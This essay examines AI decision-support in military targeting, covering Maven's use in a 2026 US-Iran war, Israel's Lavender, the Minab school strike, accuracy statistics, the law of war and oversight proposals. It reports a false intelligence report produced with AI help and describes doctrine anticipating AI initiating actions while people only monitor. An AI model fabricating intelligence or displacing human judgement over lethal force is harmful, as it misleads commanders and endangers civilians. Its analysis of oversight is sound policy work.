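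They had a good reason for showing several plans. A system that presents only its best plan, they argue, leaves the commander to accept or reject it and may lead him to ignore the system. But a longer list gives him a real choice only if he has time to examine it. If checking a plan takes two minutes, the ten plans that DASH 2's software wrote in eight seconds would take 20 minutes to check, longer than the staff took to write three. Two companies in that experiment each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Nobody will read 300 plans during a battle, so the ranking rule eliminates nearly all of them before a person sees any.

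The commander remains responsible for the mission. He can explain why he preferred the second plan to the first, but he can't explain why the software discarded or never generated another plan. The developer may be able to, if the system records its settings, the options it rejected and the scores it gave them. Staff officers who help to wargame the options also learn where each is likely to go wrong, and the commander loses that knowledge if the staff only receives the results.

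One remedy is for the staff to write at least one plan before seeing the software's list. The Army's recommender already starts from the commander's own plan, which lets him compare the alternatives with it and keeps his staff in practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide in advance when their forces may use such tools, that operators train in the tools' limits, and that units record errors by both the software and its users. It also warns that easy access to a tool can encourage hasty decisions in extreme situations, when commanders are already willing to take more risks.

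## Military target lists and command responsibility

Software that ranks whole plans is still mostly experimental, but the United States has already used target-listing software in a war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir runs for the Pentagon, to find and prioritise targets. One of the sites they hit that day was a primary school in the city of Minab.

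### How Maven turns data into targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage for objects that might appear only briefly. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it has since grown into a system that combines satellite images, other sensor data and intelligence about enemy forces. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes the display as a map with white dots. The map also holds details such as coordinates, elevation, what is at each spot, and whether it is friend or foe.

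A user can turn something on a map into a proposed target. The software then weighs the available forces and gives a commander options for a strike. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said people used to do this work by hand across eight or nine systems.

Press accounts agree that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven during the war but differ on how much it did. Newsmax says Claude let people use Maven in ordinary language. Lyngaas's sources say AI tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American newspaper reports, adds that Claude recommended targets, supplied their coordinates and put them in order of priority.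 None of these accounts explains how Claude ranked the targets. Baker (2026) objects in *Kill Chain* that the attention to Claude was misplaced, because the targeting ran on Maven, which hardly anyone was arguing about.

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, which could process about 1,000 potential targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets American forces struck in the first month of the Iran war at 13,000, or about 430 a day, which is less than a tenth of Maven's stated capacity.

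The retired general Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, has said that the speed at which the military could gather and analyse data partly limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan. With Maven, the military may instead have plenty of targets and too few people with time to check them. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, boasted that one person had done the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Even working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target.

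### What the person approving a target sees

Public descriptions of Maven mention a map, a workflow and options for a strike, but not the probability that an option will succeed or that the system has identified a building correctly. Two policy documents include confidence figures, but in hypothetical examples that don't describe Maven. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes a system that assigns 85% confidence to its identification of a vehicle as an enemy tank. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a ranked target list with a confidence level for each entry. Image-recognition software normally calculates a confidence score for each object it detects, so Maven probably contains such scores, but it is unclear who sees them.

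Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. For him, each target was a yes-or-no recommendation, even if software had already ranked the targets.

There is little public evidence of how accurate Maven is. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and may not describe the system used in 2026. They also measure only whether the software recognises an object such as a truck, which does not establish whether the truck carries ammunition or flour.

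*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence for advocates' claims that introducing Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that Maven caused it, since bombing campaigns differ in intensity and in how close the targets are to civilians. But a military that says a tool makes strikes more precise should be able to provide evidence that it does.

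The software also doesn't determine whether striking a correctly identified target does any good. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. By late November, nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

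### What 90% accuracy means for a list of people

Maven's reported targets in Iran were mostly sites and equipment, while Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, listed people. In an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. A sample check had reportedly found it right about 90% of the time. After that, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

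The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the army's records.

If a list of 1,000 people is 90% accurate, 100 of them should not be on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review the whole list in less than six hours. Confirming that each target is a man would not remove any wrongly listed men.

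The 90% is also an average over the whole list, and the chance that a particular person is a militant may be much higher or lower. Suppose the 1,000 people fall into three groups by score (the figures are invented):

| Score | People | Militants | Wrongly listed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 594 | 6 | 99% |
| Middle | 300 | 258 | 42 | 86% |
| Low | 100 | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

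An officer who knows only the list's 90% average would apply it to a man in the bottom group, who is probably not a militant. If the officer considers killing a wrongly listed person 19 times as bad as leaving a militant alone, the threshold for a strike is 95%, and 400 of the 1,000 people fall below it. The top group's 99% is also an average, and a man in that group may have a high score only because he was recently given a militant's old phone. An officer who finds this out should ignore the score.

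Average accuracy also falls when commanders ask for a longer list. Suppose a list of 1,000 names is 90% accurate, and they lower the cut-off to add 500 more, of which only 150 are right. The accuracy of the whole list drops to 70%. A test of the first 1,000 names would not measure the accuracy of the extra 500.

News reports sometimes confuse two kinds of error rate. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives Lavender a 10% false positive rate, which in statistics means that it flags 10% of the people who are not militants. That would be far worse than having 10% of the names on its list wrong. In a population of one million adults that includes 30,000 militants, a 10% false positive rate would put 97,000 people who are not militants on the list. Even if the system found every militant, fewer than a quarter of the people listed would be militants.

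### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), satellite images show that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school was in session on 28 February when at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit it.

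President Trump at first blamed Iran, without giving evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, according to unnamed officials cited by The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) and others. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

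The number of dead depends on who is counting:

- at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to Drop Site News, an investigative outlet whose count appears in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026)
- more than 150, including at least 123 children, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*
- at least 175, most of them children, according to The Intercept
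- 168 children and 14 adults, according to Iranian state media, as reported by KEYT

Iranian state media report that 168 children were killed, while Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in total. In all the counts, most of the dead were children.

The main error was that intelligence records still listed the site as a military facility. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the record. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

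Commanders may still have had reason to check. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources told CNN the military, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. This is compatible with the lost note, because a warning that a record is old doesn't show that the building has become a school.

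### Whether AI played a part

Nothing published so far shows that an AI system picked the Minab school as a target. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the New Indian Express' account of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the military used AI within a targeting process that people ran, and that the process contained a serious error about the site.

The officials Bloomberg interviewed thought reliance on AI had contributed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence,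 and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of over-reliance. People in the skin-lesion experiments followed a wrong answer on the screen, whereas the people in this case seem to have taken the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. The developer says the software was not meant to check the record.

Adding a probability to the target list probably would not have prevented the strike, because software relying on the database would have given the site a high chance of being a naval facility. The 179 data feeds would not have helped much either if several of them repeated the same old record. Anyone who counted those as separate confirmations would have made the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one X-ray twice. The date of the last check would have been more informative. Suppose records checked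 within a year are right 98% of the time, and those unchecked for seven years are right 70% of the time. If nine in ten records were recently checked, the database is about 95% accurate overall, but a commander who sees only that average can't tell which records need another look.

Some targeting experts want more automation for this reason. Software could compare a target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it. Such tools could well have caught a school with a visible playground. But if CNN's sources are right, the military already had software that warned about old intelligence, and people ignored the warnings.

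AI can also put new errors into intelligence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the military during the war and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Someone had produced the false report with the help of AI, and the military had begun planning a response to it.

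### What investigators had found by December 2026

Pentagon investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study. In October, The Straits Times reported that the internal report had been nearly complete for months, but that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had published it by December, so what the public knows of its findings comes from leaks.

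A UN-backed fact-finding mission went further than the leaked findings. It examined the Minab strike and another in the city of Lamerd, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. WBOI reported in October that the United States had announced no compensation for the families.

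### What the law asks of a commander

The rules on targeting apply whatever tool a commander uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume it is not. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the ICRC regards the duties to take precautions and avoid excessive harm as customary law, which binds every state.

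The ICRC holds that people must make these legal judgements themselves. They may use software to inform their judgements, and the law expects them to consider all available information, but relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to be enough. A calibrated probability would not remove this duty. Even if a building is 97% likely to be a command post, someone still has to judge whether the military advantage of destroying it justifies the expected deaths in the flats next door.

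Much depends on what is "feasible", and speed affects that. According to an article in War on the Rocks, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds per decision, but this assumes that one person takes every decision in turn. If 20 teams shared the work, each would have almost half an hour per target, and staff can examine fixed sites weeks before a war. The attacker also chose when the war would begin, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for the first day. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping target vetting, an optional check of the underlying intelligence, would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone carried out that check for the school.

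Command responsibility is a separate legal doctrine. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. The doctrine also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone involved believed the school was part of a naval base, it is hard to prove that anyone intended to attack civilians.

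Courts also judge a commander by what he could reasonably have believed at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway. The judges found that he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. A commander who approves a wrong target from a plausible list has a similar defence. Gary Corn, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output that came with it.

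Evidence that commanders ignored warnings would weaken this defence, because it would show they had reason to doubt the list. Without such evidence, each party can blame someone else. The analyst wrote a note, the database staff never received it, Palantir is not responsible for the data, and the commander trusted an official record. Several people could have prevented the strike, but each controlled only part of the process. This differs slightly from the gap Matthias described, in which nobody has enough control to be blamed. The targeter who clicked "accept" could easily end up in the moral crumple zone, although he may have been the least able to find the mistake.

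A commander who approves 1,000 targets from a list that is 95% accurate can expect about 50 of them to be wrong, but he doesn't know which. He may be able to defend each decision separately, since each target was very likely to be valid, even though he knew that approving the whole list would kill people by mistake. This is hard to address under law that assesses each attack separately. If the military measured error rates by type of target and age of record, commanders would at least know which entries most needed rechecking, and an investigator could ask why they had not ordered it.

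### Why the Pentagon's directive does not cover target lists

The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, was last updated in 2023. It requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves open what counts as appropriate.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain that the directive covers weapons systems but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Maven, for example, informs a person, who orders another person to launch a missile. Policymakers have paid less attention to such software because they presume that it leaves human judgement intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed, because the software narrows the options before a person sees them. The European court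 rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA about its credit scores.

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* describes the document, which replaced a September 2024 edition. The doctrine says people currently initiate actions, and it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. These passages are in a chapter on the future of targeting, so they set a direction without handing today's decisions to AI. Elsewhere, the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It acknowledges that decisions made with AI need clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

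A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon had issued a revised directive by December 2026, or whether one would cover decision support.

### Proposals for oversight

The Pentagon holds that the present rules are enough. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Assigning them this responsibility does not show that they can ensure lawful use. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

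The ICRC wants militaries to slow down where necessary. It asks for enough time to deliberate, for users who can understand and challenge the AI system's output, and for a second source to check it against. It notes that armies already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

The War on the Rocks article accepts the faster pace and argues that oversight must change to match it. It proposes that governments decide in advance which judgements humans must make, and that a second AI system then check each recommended target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. That check might have helped at Minab if the second system had used different information, such as current satellite images, but with the same database it would probably have reached the same result as the first. The article also calls for targeting systems to be auditable, so that investigators can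 reconstruct how a mistake happened, as they did after an American strike in Kabul in 2021.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover decision support. For each engagement that involves AI recommendations, the military would name one accountable person in the chain of command, and operators would have to review every target at each stage. This would make it harder for people to pass the blame. But if the named officer has five minutes per target, the rule mainly determines in advance who will be blamed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the military to keep logs and the AI's written reasoning. Logs of what a commander saw would be good evidence, but the written reasoning may not show what caused the recommendation.

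### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the final step, the decision to fire. The company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Hegseth called an "ideological lunatic", argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

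According to Money.bg, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology hours before the bombing of Iran began, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The military kept using Claude in Maven because it depended on the model too heavily to remove it mid-war. Anthropic filed two federal lawsuits against the administration. Newsmax reported in April that the Pentagon had said Google, OpenAI and xAI were possible replacements.

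The argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer knows its model's weaknesses and should not supply it for uses where it expects the model to fail. The argument against it is that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier's conditions could hinder military operations during a war. The military can also avoid these conditions by changing suppliers, so the conditions offer less lasting protection than a law would.

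Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's would have kept Claude out of Maven's target lists. Anthropic objected to weapons that fire without a human decision, and the Pentagon says people decided on every strike in Iran, including the one that destroyed the school.
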